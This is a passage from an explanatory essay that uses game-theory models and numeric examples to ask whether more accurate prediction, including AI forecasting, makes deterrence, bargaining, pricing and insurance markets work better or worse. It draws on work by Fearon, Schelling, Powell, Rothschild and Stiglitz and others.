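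Later research has weakened the Iraq example. According to War on the Rocks, scholars have found no evidence of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records, and the Iraqi general who coined "deterrence by doubt" later backed away from it. The regime had also been telling the world for a decade that it had no such weapons. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues instead in *Cheater's Dilemma* that sanctions were unlikely to be lifted whether the regime confessed more about past programmes or kept denying them, and that the leadership had trouble controlling its own officials. According to the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar on *Cheater's Dilemma*, officials still acted as if they had something to hide after Saddam ordered full cooperation in 1995. The model may still be right about incentives, but Iraq is poor evidence that a government has followed them.

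### When better intelligence prevents an attack

Iraq also fits the model badly because the model's opportunist attacks a country that has no weapons, while the United States invaded Iraq believing that Iraq had them. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a strong state that wants to attack a weak one only if the weak state is building a bomb. The strong state's intelligence system reports "bomb" or "no bomb", and both sides know how often it is right. The weak state can prove its innocence by opening its facilities, but some governments would rather be attacked than suffer the loss of face.

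In their example, nine governments in ten feel this way. The weak state badly wants a bomb. Having one and not being attacked is worth 1 to it. Having no bomb is worth 0.15 if it isn't attacked and 0.1 if it is. Building a bomb and losing it in an attack is worth 0. Their formulas give these results at different levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of the strong state's intelligence | Chance that the weak state builds a bomb | Chance that the strong state attacks |
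|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 78% |
| 80% | 74% | 73% |
| 95% | 6% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |

When reports are 80 percent accurate, a weak state that builds a bomb has a one-in-five chance of getting a false "no bomb" report, which is enough to make building attractive. The strong state knows this, so it distrusts "no bomb" reports. Even when the weak state has not built a bomb and the report is correct, the strong state attacks 37.5 percent of the time.

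When intelligence is 95 percent accurate, building a bomb is rarely worth the risk for the weak state. Because bombs are then so unlikely, a "bomb" report has almost an even chance of being wrong, and the strong state sometimes ignores it. Below about 86 percent accuracy, better intelligence can instead make the weak state more likely to build a bomb, because the strong state becomes more willing to believe a false "no bomb" report.

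Both sides gain from more accurate intelligence, so the weak state might even want to help its enemy's spies. It can also replace inspections. At 80 percent accuracy, governments that don't much mind inspectors let them in, but at 95 percent they refuse, because the enemy's spies will probably clear them anyway.

Better intelligence prevents attacks here because the weak state knows about it before deciding whether to build. In a related model, where the weak state either already has a bomb or doesn't, Jelnov and colleagues find that very accurate intelligence can make an attack more likely. *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, also considers a government without a bomb that hopes to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad. Leaders may not act on what their own or their allies' analysts tell them. The Cipher Brief questioned whether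 Israel's justification for bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 was consistent with longstanding US intelligence assessments.

The result also changes if the strong state keeps the accuracy of its intelligence secret. *Attacking a nuclear facility* (Ma and Biran, 2023) shows that the outcome then depends on how accurate the weak state thinks the intelligence is. The higher its estimate, the less aggressively both sides behave. Actual improvements in accuracy may not benefit the weak state, and sometimes they don't benefit the strong state either.

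An earlier paper, *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019), gives an example of how much secrecy can matter. A weak state does not know how accurate a strong state's intelligence system is, and thinks any accuracy between 50 and 100 percent is equally likely. If the weak state refuses inspections, it builds a bomb two times in three, and the strong state attacks whenever its system reports one. If the system is nearly perfect, the strong state therefore attacks about two times in three. If both sides had known the system was that accurate, the weak state would almost never have built a bomb and the strong state would almost never have attacked. A state that secretly acquires a much better predictor can destroy more bombs, but its rival would have built fewer if convinced that the predictor worked.

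Interfering with the predictor can backfire too. In the same example, suppose the weak state gets a jammer that makes the intelligence useless half the time, and the strong state knows about it. The weak state builds a bomb more often, but the strong state starts attacking even after some "no bomb" reports. The weak state's expected payoff falls from 0.25 to about 0.21, so it would be better off if it could credibly give up the jammer.

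### One shared forecast or two private ones

Two states can know each other's weapons while each is still unsure how much the other values peace. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, study two armed groups that repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. Suppose that, to each group, lasting peace is worth 10, striking first 8, attacking at the same time as the other 3, and suffering a surprise attack 0.

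If these values are common knowledge, peace is an equilibrium because 10 is more than 8. War is also an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack prefers 3 to 0, but neither side has to attack.

Suppose the game is played for a single round, the value of peace can vary, and each side has its own reading of that value, accurate to within 0.01. A side whose reading was below 8 would attack whatever it expected the other to do. A side with a reading of 8 would think the other's reading was about as likely to be below 8 as above it. Staying peaceful would then be worth about half of 8, or 4, while attacking would be worth the average of 8 and 3, or 5.5, so that side would attack too. This makes attacking the better choice for a side whose reading is slightly above 8, then for one whose reading is slightly higher again, and so on up to 11, where half the value of peace equals 5.5.

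With readings close to 10, both sides therefore attack, although both know that peace is worth more than any attack. Making the readings more precise doesn't help, because a side at the edge of attacking is always unsure which side of that edge the other is on. In this symmetric case, peace survives small private differences only if it is worth more than

8 + 3 − 0 = 11,

which is the value of striking first, plus what a side gains by attacking an aggressor instead of waiting to be hit.

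A shared forecast avoids this problem. If both sides see the same published estimate of 10 and rely on it alone, neither has to wonder what the other has read. The estimate could even be off by 1, since 9 is still more than 8. An imprecise public forecast can therefore support a peace that two very precise private ones would destroy. Chassang and Padro i Miquel's result applies when the two sides' private readings are much more precise than their shared public information, as they could be if each rival built a powerful predictor and kept its output secret.

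Real leaders are unlikely to follow all of such a long chain of reasoning, but they don't need to. With these payoffs, a leader who puts the chance of attack above 40 percent already does better by striking first.

The same condition explains why weapons deter in some conflicts and not in others. Suppose both groups acquire better guns, which reduce the value of striking first to 7, attacking together to 2 and being surprised to −4. Under common knowledge, peace becomes easier because it has to be worth only 7. With private readings, peace becomes harder because it must be worth 7 + 2 + 4 = 13. Nuclear weapons could make all three outcomes about equally disastrous, which would leave little reason to strike first out of greed or fear. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped prevent a superpower war while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled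 civil wars in Africa.

Anything that makes a surprise attack less damaging to its victim can also help. Suppose both groups expect peacekeepers to arrive late in a war, which raises the three values from 8, 3 and 0 to 8.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Under common knowledge, this only makes attacking more tempting. With private readings, the value that peace must exceed falls from 11 to 9.5, so peace holds.

### Threats that nobody fully controls

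Governments can also be uncertain whether a rival would carry out a threat. In the late 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling asked how a state could credibly threaten a nuclear war that would destroy it too. His answer was a "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose a territory is worth 10 to a challenger and 30 to its defender, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The defender would never start a nuclear war on purpose over the territory. But it might fight a conventional war that had a 2 percent chance of turning nuclear, which is an expected loss of 20 for each side. That is less than the territory is worth to the defender but more than it is worth to the challenger, who does better by staying away.

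This threat would survive even if the challenger could read the defender's mind and learn that no leader meant to order a launch, because the 2 percent risk would remain.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, shows that the risk of a nuclear accident can weaken the defender. In his main model, each side knows how much the other values the territory and is uncertain only about how a war would go. The longer a conventional war lasts, the more chances for a nuclear accident. To deter a challenge, the defender must have enough troops to make war unattractive to the challenger and must also be willing to fight.

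Suppose that war costs each side 10 a year, that an evenly matched war lasts three months on average, and that the risk of a nuclear accident adds an expected 2 a year to each side's costs. If the territory is worth 6 to each side, the defender would need a 60 percent chance of winning to deter a challenge without the nuclear risk. The nuclear risk lowers that to 50 percent because it makes the challenger more afraid to fight. If the territory is worth only 4, the nuclear risk instead raises the required chance from 60 to 67 percent, because the challenger already had little reason to fight and the defender now needs better odds to be willing to fight.

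Schram finds that nuclear risk leads to fewer wars, though sometimes only because the defender gives in. Nuclear risk also gives both sides a reason to end a war quickly, which can lead them to use more force. He suggests that this helps explain why the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops against the Hungarian Revolution in 1956 and defeated it in about eight days.

In this model, better inference about resolve would change nothing, since each side already knows the other's resolve. Technology that prevented accidents would matter more. It would make any war safer, but that could make the most valuable territory harder to defend with a given number of troops.

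### Ambiguity over Taiwan

The United States has never unconditionally promised to defend Taiwan. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes the theory behind this policy as "dual deterrence", in which China holds back because the United States might fight, and Taiwan avoids provoking China because the United States might not.

If China and Taiwan agreed on the chance of American help, the United States would find it hard to deter China while also getting Taiwan to spend enough on its own defence. Suppose China will attack unless it thinks the chance is at least 70 percent, and Taiwan will spend enough only if it thinks the chance is below 40 percent. No single figure satisfies both conditions. But if both governments know only that the chance is between 20 and 90 percent, a cautious China will plan for 90 and a cautious Taiwan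 for 20.

*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* uses a formal model to show that ambiguity about whether the United States would defend Taiwan deters war better than a firm promise or neutrality, provided people can't put odds on what it will do. If a forecaster convinced both China and Taiwan that the true chance was 55 percent, the ambiguity would no longer deter China or push Taiwan to spend on defence. If only China learned the figure, it would attack at 55 percent but not at 90. If only Taiwan learned that the figure was 90 percent, China would stay deterred but Taiwan might spend too little on defence.

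The argument depends on both governments planning for the worst. A Chinese leader who assumed the best would plan for 20 percent and attack. The strategy also works only while the United States is sufficiently stronger than China. If China became strong enough to offer Taiwan guarantees of its own, the United States could keep Taiwan from changing sides only by making a firm promise.

Critics doubt that the policy deters China even now. Just Security's *Strategic Ambiguity Isn't Working to Deter China on Taiwan* argues that American vagueness discourages other countries from committing to help, since each hopes that another will take on the burden. Benson notes in *Constructing International Security* that many people blame Britain's vague commitment to France and Russia in July 1914 for helping to cause the First World War. Kristofer Seibt, a US Army strategist, thinks the risk of uncontrolled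 escalation might still deter China whatever Washington intends, but he calls relying on it "deeply unsatisfying". He thinks it can work only if Chinese leaders believe in that risk and find it intolerable.

China can study American intentions without a superhuman predictor. A December article in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that a new US strategy document had visibly weakened the US political commitment to Taiwan, and that Beijing would easily recognize this. A predictor with access to private messages might reveal more about American leaders' current plans.

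But those plans could change after an attack. Modern War Institute's *The Corcyra Dilemma* points out that challenging a commitment can make it more valuable, leaving the United States less free to stay out than it had thought. An American president might sincerely intend not to fight, then decide otherwise once missiles were falling. China would have to forecast a decision that nobody had yet made, under conditions that an attack would create. AI forecasters are weak at such conditional questions.

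## Does better prediction make bargaining fail less often?

A war over Taiwan would destroy much of what the two sides were fighting for, and both know this in advance. The same is true of most wars, so it is puzzling that governments don't agree to the likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) illustrates the puzzle with two people who can either agree on how to divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

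More generally, suppose A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cause A and B losses worth the fractions *a* and *b* of the prize. A would rather settle than fight if its share is above *p* − *a*, and B would rather settle if A's share is below *p* + *b*. The gap between these limits, called the *bargaining range*, has width *a* + *b*, the two sides' combined losses from fighting. So whenever fighting causes losses, some settlement is better for both sides than war, provided that they can divide the prize or compensate each other and that neither is risk-seeking.

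Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fight. They may have private information and a motive to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to a settlement. Better prediction could help with the first problem.

If both people in the example were sure of winning, each would value fighting at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. Sharing what they knew would show that at least one was wrong, but neither has much reason to believe the other. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. It couldn't just tell the Russians this, because they would have suspected a bluff, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely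 to work.

A predictor can infer an opponent's strength without relying on the opponent's claims. If Russian analysts had inferred Japan's real strength, the Tsar would have had a reason to offer concessions over Korea and Manchuria, but also a reason to send reinforcements first and concede less.

### Who gains when the guessing stops

Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1. The proposer makes a single offer, and the receiver accepts it or goes to war. War is worth 0.3 to the proposer. Its value to the receiver is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, and only the receiver knows the figure. War is worth at most 0.9 to the two states combined, so there is always a settlement that both prefer to war.

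The receiver accepts an offer of *x* if war is worth no more than *x* to it. The proposer therefore expects

(1 − *x*)(*x* − 0.2)/0.4 + 0.3(0.6 − *x*)/0.4,

which is highest when *x* is 0.45. A higher offer would win over some stronger receivers but would also give more to all the weaker ones, who would have accepted anyway. At 0.45, war follows 37.5 percent of the time. The proposer could rule out war by offering 0.6, but it would then keep only 0.4, and the gamble earns it about 0.46 on average.

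If the proposer can infer the receiver's war payoff exactly, it offers that amount and there is no war. The proposer's average payoff rises to 0.60, while the receiver's falls from about 0.48 to 0.40. Only weaker receivers are worse off. A receiver with a war payoff of 0.2 used to get 0.45 because the proposer couldn't tell it from a stronger one. Now it gets 0.2. The 0.25 it loses was its *information rent*, the additional payoff a player gets because others do not know its type. Receivers strong enough to refuse 0.45 get the same as before.

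Less precise inference has a different effect, as the table shows.

| What the proposer knows about the receiver's war payoff | Chance of war | Proposer's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is between 0.2 and 0.6 | 37.5% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Which half of that range it is in | 12.5% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Which quarter of that range it is in | 0% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| The exact figure | 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

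If the proposer knows which half of the range the figure is in, two thirds of the wars no longer occur, and receivers lose nothing on average. Once the proposer knows which quarter it is in, no wars occur, and any further precision only transfers money from the receiver to the proposer.

These results assume that the proposer knows how accurate its predictor is. Suppose the predictor is always slightly wrong, too low as often as too high, and the proposer treats its estimates as exact. Half the offers will then be slightly too small and lead to war, a higher rate than with no predictor. A cautious proposer would avoid this by adding a small margin to each offer.

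### Why the loser creates new secrets

A receiver that expects to lose 0.08 on average to the other side's predictor would give something up to become harder to predict. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) show that states would create uncertainty about themselves even if they began with no secrets. In their models, two states invest in military capacity before they bargain, and each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how much it has invested, even though this creates a risk of war.

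To see why, suppose the proposer in the example above has learned that the receiver's war payoff is only 0.2. Before the offer arrives, the receiver can secretly spend 0.05 on shelters and supplies that raise this payoff to 0.6 and leave the proposer's at 0.3. If the proposer were sure the receiver had not prepared, it would offer 0.2, and the receiver would do better to prepare and fight. If the proposer were sure the receiver had prepared, it would offer 0.6, and the receiver would do better to save the money and accept.

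In equilibrium, the receiver prepares 80 percent of the time, and the proposer offers 0.6 seven times out of eight and 0.2 otherwise. War occurs when a prepared receiver gets the low offer, which happens 10 percent of the time. The receiver's expected payoff is 0.55, much better than 0.2. As with deterrence by doubt, a receiver that has not prepared benefits from keeping the proposer unsure whether it has.

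If the proposer's predictor could also detect the shelters, the receiver would build them every time and the risk of war would disappear again. Both sides' average payoffs would stay the same. Better prediction therefore prevents war in this example only if it can also detect whatever the receiver does next to evade it.

### Paying to learn one's own strength

Governments are often unsure of their own strength too, and may use secret exercises, weapons tests or proxy wars to learn about it. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) analyses bargaining in which the side receiving an offer can spend resources beforehand to learn its payoff from war. The side making the offer can't see whether the other side has done this or what it has learned.

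Their formulas can be applied to a version of the earlier example in which the receiver starts out knowing only that its war payoff is between 0.2 and 0.6. An uninformed receiver expects 0.4 from war, so a proposer that expects it to stay uninformed offers 0.4. But learning is most attractive at this offer, because a receiver that is indifferent between accepting and fighting is the most likely to change its decision once it is informed. Knowing its exact war payoff is then worth 0.05 to the receiver.

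| Cost of learning | Chance that the receiver learns its strength | Offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.028 | 100% | 0.45 | 37.5% |
| 0.04 | 87% | 0.42 | 39% |
| Just below 0.05 | 80% | 0.40 | 40% |
| Above 0.05 | 0% | 0.40 | 0% |

War is most likely when learning has a moderate cost. At a cost of 0.04, the receiver would not learn if it expected the generous offer of 0.45, but it would if it expected 0.40. It therefore learns sometimes, and the proposer offers between 0.40 and 0.45. War becomes more likely as the cost rises towards 0.05, because the offers become less generous. The receiver also learns less often, which makes war less likely, but this effect is smaller.

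AI could therefore make war more likely by making it cheaper for a state to assess its own forces. In this example, the chance of war jumps from zero to 40 percent when the cost of assessment falls below 0.05, and it is still 37.5 percent when assessment is almost free. The risk would disappear if the proposer could also infer what the receiver had learned. The proposer would then match its offer to what the receiver knew, so the receiver would have no reason to pay to learn more.

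Ignorance can also cause war in this model. Suppose war would reduce the two sides' combined payoff by only 0.1, and the receiver's unknown strength affects which side would win. A proposer that expects an informed receiver offers 0.30, hoping the receiver has learned that it is weak. An uninformed receiver expects 0.40 from fighting, so it refuses. When learning would reduce the receiver's payoff by just over 0.0125, the receiver stays uninformed about one time in nine, and the chance of war is 78 percent, compared with 75 percent when the receiver always learns.

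The model allows only one offer, but real governments can keep talking. Still, there is some historical evidence that shared knowledge helps prevent conflict. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Tchaouchev's research on fifteenth-century artillery, which found that uncertainty about cannons increased conflict at first. States learned from later battles what cannons could do, and conflict declined as their beliefs converged.

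### What reconnaissance satellites did

Satellites are a more recent example of technology that made armies easier to observe. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, studied pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010. They found that serious, high-casualty disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was strongest when both did. Statistical significance isn't a measure of how many disputes satellites prevented.

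Early and Gartzke explain in an article for the Lowy Institute that satellites make surprise attacks harder. Most spying stops working once the target discovers it, but a country can't easily hide its army from a satellite even when it knows the satellite is there. A potential attacker therefore knows its preparations are visible.

Fearon's account of first-strike advantages shows how better prediction could help bargaining succeed even if neither side has private information. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, war would cost each of them 0.1, and whichever attacks by surprise wins 70 percent of the time. Each expects 0.6 from a surprise attack, so no division can satisfy both. If satellites rule out surprise and make the odds even, each needs only 0.4 to accept peace, and many peaceful divisions become possible. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every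 peaceful division, but he thinks they narrow the range.

The evidence is limited because countries did not get satellites at random. Early and Gartzke adjusted for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, but countries with satellites may still have differed in other ways that made them less likely to fight. The United States and the Soviet Union acquired satellites in the same decades that they built secure second-strike forces, so nuclear deterrence may explain some of the effect. The data also include only about ten years in which good commercial images were widely available.

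Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that losing the element of surprise might make Vladimir Putin hesitate. They also noted that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why. Russia invaded even though the world had watched its forces assemble. Early and Gartzke later wrote in 360info that satellites are like security cameras, which deter many crimes but not all.

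One invasion does not refute a finding about sixty years of disputes, but it shows that seeing an army is much easier than inferring what its leaders want or how hard their opponents will resist. AI might help more with those questions, though leaders can hide their intentions in more ways than they can hide a column of tanks.

### Buyers, sellers and strikes

Private information also prevents deals in ordinary commerce. Suppose the highest price a buyer would pay and the lowest price a seller would accept are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and each person knows only their own figure. Trade is worthwhile whenever the buyer's figure is higher. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens if both people take part voluntarily, act in their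 own interest and receive no outside money. The result holds whenever the ranges of possible figures overlap, so that neither side can be sure in advance that trade is worthwhile.

The difficulty is that both people have to be rewarded for honesty. Suppose an item is worth $70 to the buyer and $40 to the seller, so trade creates a gain of $30. If the buyer pays the value the seller reports and the seller receives the value the buyer reports, the buyer has no reason to understate the item's value and the seller has no reason to overstate it. But the buyer then pays $40 and the seller receives $70, so an outsider has to contribute the other $30.

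In this example, the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's figure is at least $25 above the seller's. Trade is worthwhile half the time but happens only 28 percent of the time. Since the missed trades are the least valuable, the two people still get about 84 percent of the possible gains. Fearon cites this theorem to support his suggestion that private information causes more trouble between states when the bargaining range is narrow.

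If the seller can infer the most the buyer would pay, it can charge almost exactly that amount, and every worthwhile trade takes place. The seller then receives all the gains, an average of about $16.70. Under the best procedure without inference, the buyer and seller would each get about $7 on average if they split the gains equally.

A union and an employer can fail to agree for a similar reason. Suppose a firm has either $2 million or $6 million to share, only the firm knows which, and a fair settlement would give the union half. If the union always accepted $1 million when the firm said it had $2 million, a firm with $6 million would say the same and keep $5 million. Strikes can discourage this lie. Suppose a strike would leave both sides with nothing. If at least 40 percent of claims of $2 million led to a strike, a firm with $6 million could expect at most $3 million from lying, which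 it would get anyway by being honest.

*Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment that created this kind of conflict. Two people had a few seconds to divide a sum that only one of them knew, and neither got anything if they failed to agree. A machine-learning model could predict some of these failures from how the two behaved early in the bargaining, about as accurately as predictions based on the size of the sum. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, machine learning suits this task because it can search many possible clues for the ones that predict the result.

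Predicting a strike doesn't necessarily make it possible to prevent one. If a mediator stepped in whenever a strike was likely and settled the dispute for $1 million, a firm with $6 million could safely claim to have only $2 million. Inferring how much money the firm has would work better, because the union would no longer need strikes to discourage lying.

### Prices set for one person

Companies can already use machine learning to estimate what individual customers will pay. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested this at an online recruiting company, using data from an experiment that showed customers randomly chosen prices. Personalized prices raised expected profits by 19 percent compared with the best single price. Customers as a group were worse off, but more than 60 percent of them benefited from lower prices.

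Dubé and Misra's simulations also suggested that giving the company more detailed data does not always hurt customers. To see why, suppose three customers would each pay $30 for a product that costs nothing to make, and three others would pay $10. The best single price is $30, which earns $90 from three sales. Suppose the seller then gets a predictor that mistakes one of the $30 customers for a $10 customer. The seller charges that customer and the three $10 customers $10 each, and charges the other two $30. All six buy, the seller earns $100, and the misjudged customer saves $20. A perfect predictor would raise the seller's earnings to $120 and leave no customer with any gain.

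Customers can respond by hiding how much they want something, for example by browsing less or using a different account. One company's results may not apply to others, particularly where competitors can offer a customer a lower price. But the pattern resembles the one in the war example, where rough inference made more agreements possible and precise inference mainly changed who gained from them.

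### Investments that depend on secrecy

People may also act differently before bargaining starts if they expect the other side to predict them well. Suppose a bakery can spend $3,000 adapting its kitchen to an oven that only one supplier sells. The oven is worth $4,000 to the bakery in its present kitchen and $10,000 in an adapted one. For simplicity, assume the oven costs the supplier nothing. Adapting the kitchen is worthwhile, since it adds $6,000 of value for $3,000.

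But if the supplier can see the adapted kitchen and can commit to a final price, it will charge $10,000, and the bakery will lose the $3,000 it spent. The bakery foresees this, so it doesn't adapt its kitchen and pays $4,000 for the oven. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

Now suppose the supplier can't see the kitchen. If it can name only one price, the bakery adapts 40 percent of the time, and the supplier charges $4,000 half the time and $10,000 the other half. Neither side gains on average, because the supplier sometimes asks too much and loses the sale.

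The result is much better if the supplier can keep making new offers. Faruk Gul's *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem* (2001) showed that the investment becomes almost efficient as the time between these offers shrinks. A supplier whose first price is refused can't be sure that the kitchen is adapted, so it is tempted to cut the price, and a bakery with an adapted kitchen can wait for the cut. In the example, the bakery almost always adapts and pays about $7,000, so it recovers the $3,000 it spent. The supplier also earns about $3,000 more than it would if it could see the kitchen.

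If the supplier openly acquires a predictor that can infer whether the kitchen is adapted, the bakery stops adapting and the supplier's earnings fall from about $7,000 to $4,000. If the supplier acquired the predictor secretly, it could charge $10,000 to bakeries that had already adapted, but only until other bakeries found out. The bakery needs protection mainly before it spends money on adapting, and a long-term contract that fixed the oven's price in advance could provide it without the bakery having to hide whether it has adapted.

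### When both sides know everything

Agreements between hostile states lack the reliable court enforcement that makes contracts work. Fearon's second explanation for war, the inability to commit, therefore applies even when both sides have perfect information.

Suppose a prize pays 1 this year and 1 next year. A declining state would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but next year its chance will fall to 0.3. The winner keeps the prize from then on, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, its rival will need to offer it only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 next year to avoid war. Even if the rival gives up the whole prize this year, the declining state gets only 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so it attacks.

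Both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 1.4 over the two years and its rival 0.6, since the rival expects only 0.5 from war. But the rival would have to leave the declining state at least 0.4 next year, even though the rival would then be strong enough to take more. It can't make a believable promise to do so, even if both states know all these figures.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid changes in power cause several kinds of war in this way. If the declining state's chance fell only to 0.5, its rival would offer it 0.4 next year, and a large enough concession this year could prevent the war. Powell also describes states that prefer to fight because trying to eliminate a threat would cost less than paying for enough forces to deter it indefinitely.

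He thinks private information is a poor explanation for many long wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. By then, both sides usually understand each other's abilities and determination fairly well. Learning more can even make war more likely. In the 1930s, Britain was uncertain how much Hitler wanted and made concessions that it hoped would satisfy him. As it became clearer that he wanted more than Britain could accept, Britain became more willing to fight.

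A forecast could have the same effect on the declining state. Suppose it wrongly believed that its chance of winning would still be 0.7 next year. It would expect its rival to offer 0.6 then, so it would accept 0.7 this year without a war. An accurate forecast of its decline would lead it to attack. The peace depends on the state's false belief, and correcting that belief makes the state better off and its rival much worse off.

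## Would accurate risk prediction end insurance?

An accurate forecast helped the declining state, but in insurance it can leave everyone worse off, at least if they judge before they know their own risk group. The harm is small while predictions are only modestly accurate and both insurers and customers have them. If only customers have them, the market can fail much sooner as accuracy improves.

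### What early knowledge costs

Suppose everyone in a large town has wealth of 100 and a 25 percent chance of losing 64 in a fire. An insurer that covers them all pays out an average of 16 per person. If it has no running costs, it can sell full cover for 16, which leaves everyone with 84 for certain.

To compare this with going uninsured, we need a measure of how much people dislike risk. Suppose a person's *utility*, the satisfaction they get from their wealth, is the square root of that wealth. An uninsured person has a utility of 10 without a fire and 6 with one, for an average of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. A guaranteed wealth of 81 would give the same utility. Insurance guarantees 84, so it is worth 3 to each person.

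If everyone learns who will have a fire before anyone buys cover, no insurer will charge less than 64 to someone who is certain to lose 64, and nobody else needs a policy. Three quarters of the town keep 100 and the rest are left with 36. Before learning which group they were in, people would have valued this prospect at 81, the same as having no insurance. The fires destroy no more than before, but people can no longer share the cost, which is known as the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer observed that a community in this position would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until trading was over, and in this town each person would pay up to 3.

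Less complete predictions do less harm, as long as insurers and customers both have them.

| What everyone learns before buying | Fair premiums | Value before learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 84 |
| Half the town has a 10% risk and half 40% | 6.40 or 25.60 | 83.7 |
| Half has no risk and half 50% | 0 or 32 | 83.2 |
| A quarter has an 85% risk and the rest 5% | 54.40 or 3.20 | 82.2 |
| Exactly who will have a fire | 64 or 0 | 81 |

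Splitting the town into groups with 10 and 40 percent risks removes only about a tenth of the benefit of insurance. For two equal groups, doubling the gap between their risks roughly quadruples the loss. The loss therefore depends on how well a predictor separates people by risk, which today's disease predictors do only roughly.

Running costs would end some insurance before prediction became perfect. In this example, a person with risk *p* will pay at most 16*p*(1 − *p*) more than the fair premium. This extra amount is 3 at a risk of 25 percent but only 0.76 at 5 percent. If each policy costs the insurer 1 to run, nobody with a risk below about 7 percent or above about 93 percent will buy one.

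### When both sides know

When everyone can see who has a 10 percent risk and who has a 40 percent risk, both groups still buy full cover. The low-risk half end up with 93.60 and the high-risk half with 74.40. The market works, but people can no longer insure against turning out to be a high risk. Friedman compares this with being born poor, which nobody can insure against because the result is known before anyone could sign a contract.

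Hiding a bad result doesn't help once insurers are allowed to ask for tests. Friedman points out that an insurer will assume anyone who refuses a test has already taken it and got a bad result.

The effect on insurance also depends on how far ahead losses can be predicted. In the Wisconsin School of Business's *The Crystal Ball Paradox* (2026), the insurance economist Justin Sydnor warns about models that could predict three or six months ahead which houses will burn or be hit by hail. A family's premium would then equal its loss. But a forecast can't change the terms of a policy that both sides have already signed. If forecasts reach three months ahead and policies last a year, only losses in the first three months are foreseeable at renewal. Longer policies would make a smaller share of losses foreseeable at renewal, provided that the insurer couldn't cancel the policies early.

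### When only the buyer knows

Adverse selection is the tendency of the highest-risk customers to be the ones who accept an insurer's offer. It begins when customers know their own risks and insurers don't. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) applied the reasoning from his used-car example to older people who had trouble buying medical insurance.

In the town, an insurer that can't tell the groups apart might offer everyone full cover for a premium of 16. People with a 10 percent risk will pay at most 7.84, so they leave. Only people with a 40 percent risk remain, and the premium rises to 25.60. These customers pay what they would have paid if the insurer had known their risk, while the low-risk people have no cover.

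This can happen even when the predictions are much too weak to do serious damage if both sides share them. If the two risks were 21 and 29 percent, everyone would still buy insurance at a price of 16. At 20 and 30 percent, the low-risk half would leave, and the value of the arrangement before anyone learned their risk would fall from 84 to 82.7. If insurers could also see the predictions, that value would fall by only 0.03.

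Insurers can recover some of the lost trade by selling partial cover. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) analysed a market in which customers reveal their risk through the policy they choose. If some customers have a 10 percent risk of loss and others have a 40 percent risk, an insurer could offer full cover for 25.60 and a cheaper policy that pays about 14 percent of the loss. High-risk people prefer full cover because having so little cover is dangerous for them, while low-risk people take the cheaper policy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) calls this screening.

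| Who knows about the 10% and 40% risks | Low-risk people's position is worth | High-risk people's position is worth | Value before learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Buyers and insurers | 93.6 | 74.4 | 83.7 |
| Only buyers, and insurers also sell partial cover | 92.6 | 74.4 | 83.3 |
| Only buyers, and insurers sell only full cover | 92.2 | 74.4 | 83.0 |

The two groups can still share some risk if their risks are closer together. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko let insurers and customers choose what to disclose and let customers hold more than one policy. In their equilibrium, everyone buys the amount of cover that low-risk people want at the average price, and high-risk people buy the rest at a price based on their own risk. If the groups' risks were 20 and 30 percent, the shared policy would pay about 36 percent of the loss. If they were 10 and 40 percent, low-risk people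 would want no cover at the average price, so the groups would share nothing.

### When only the insurer knows

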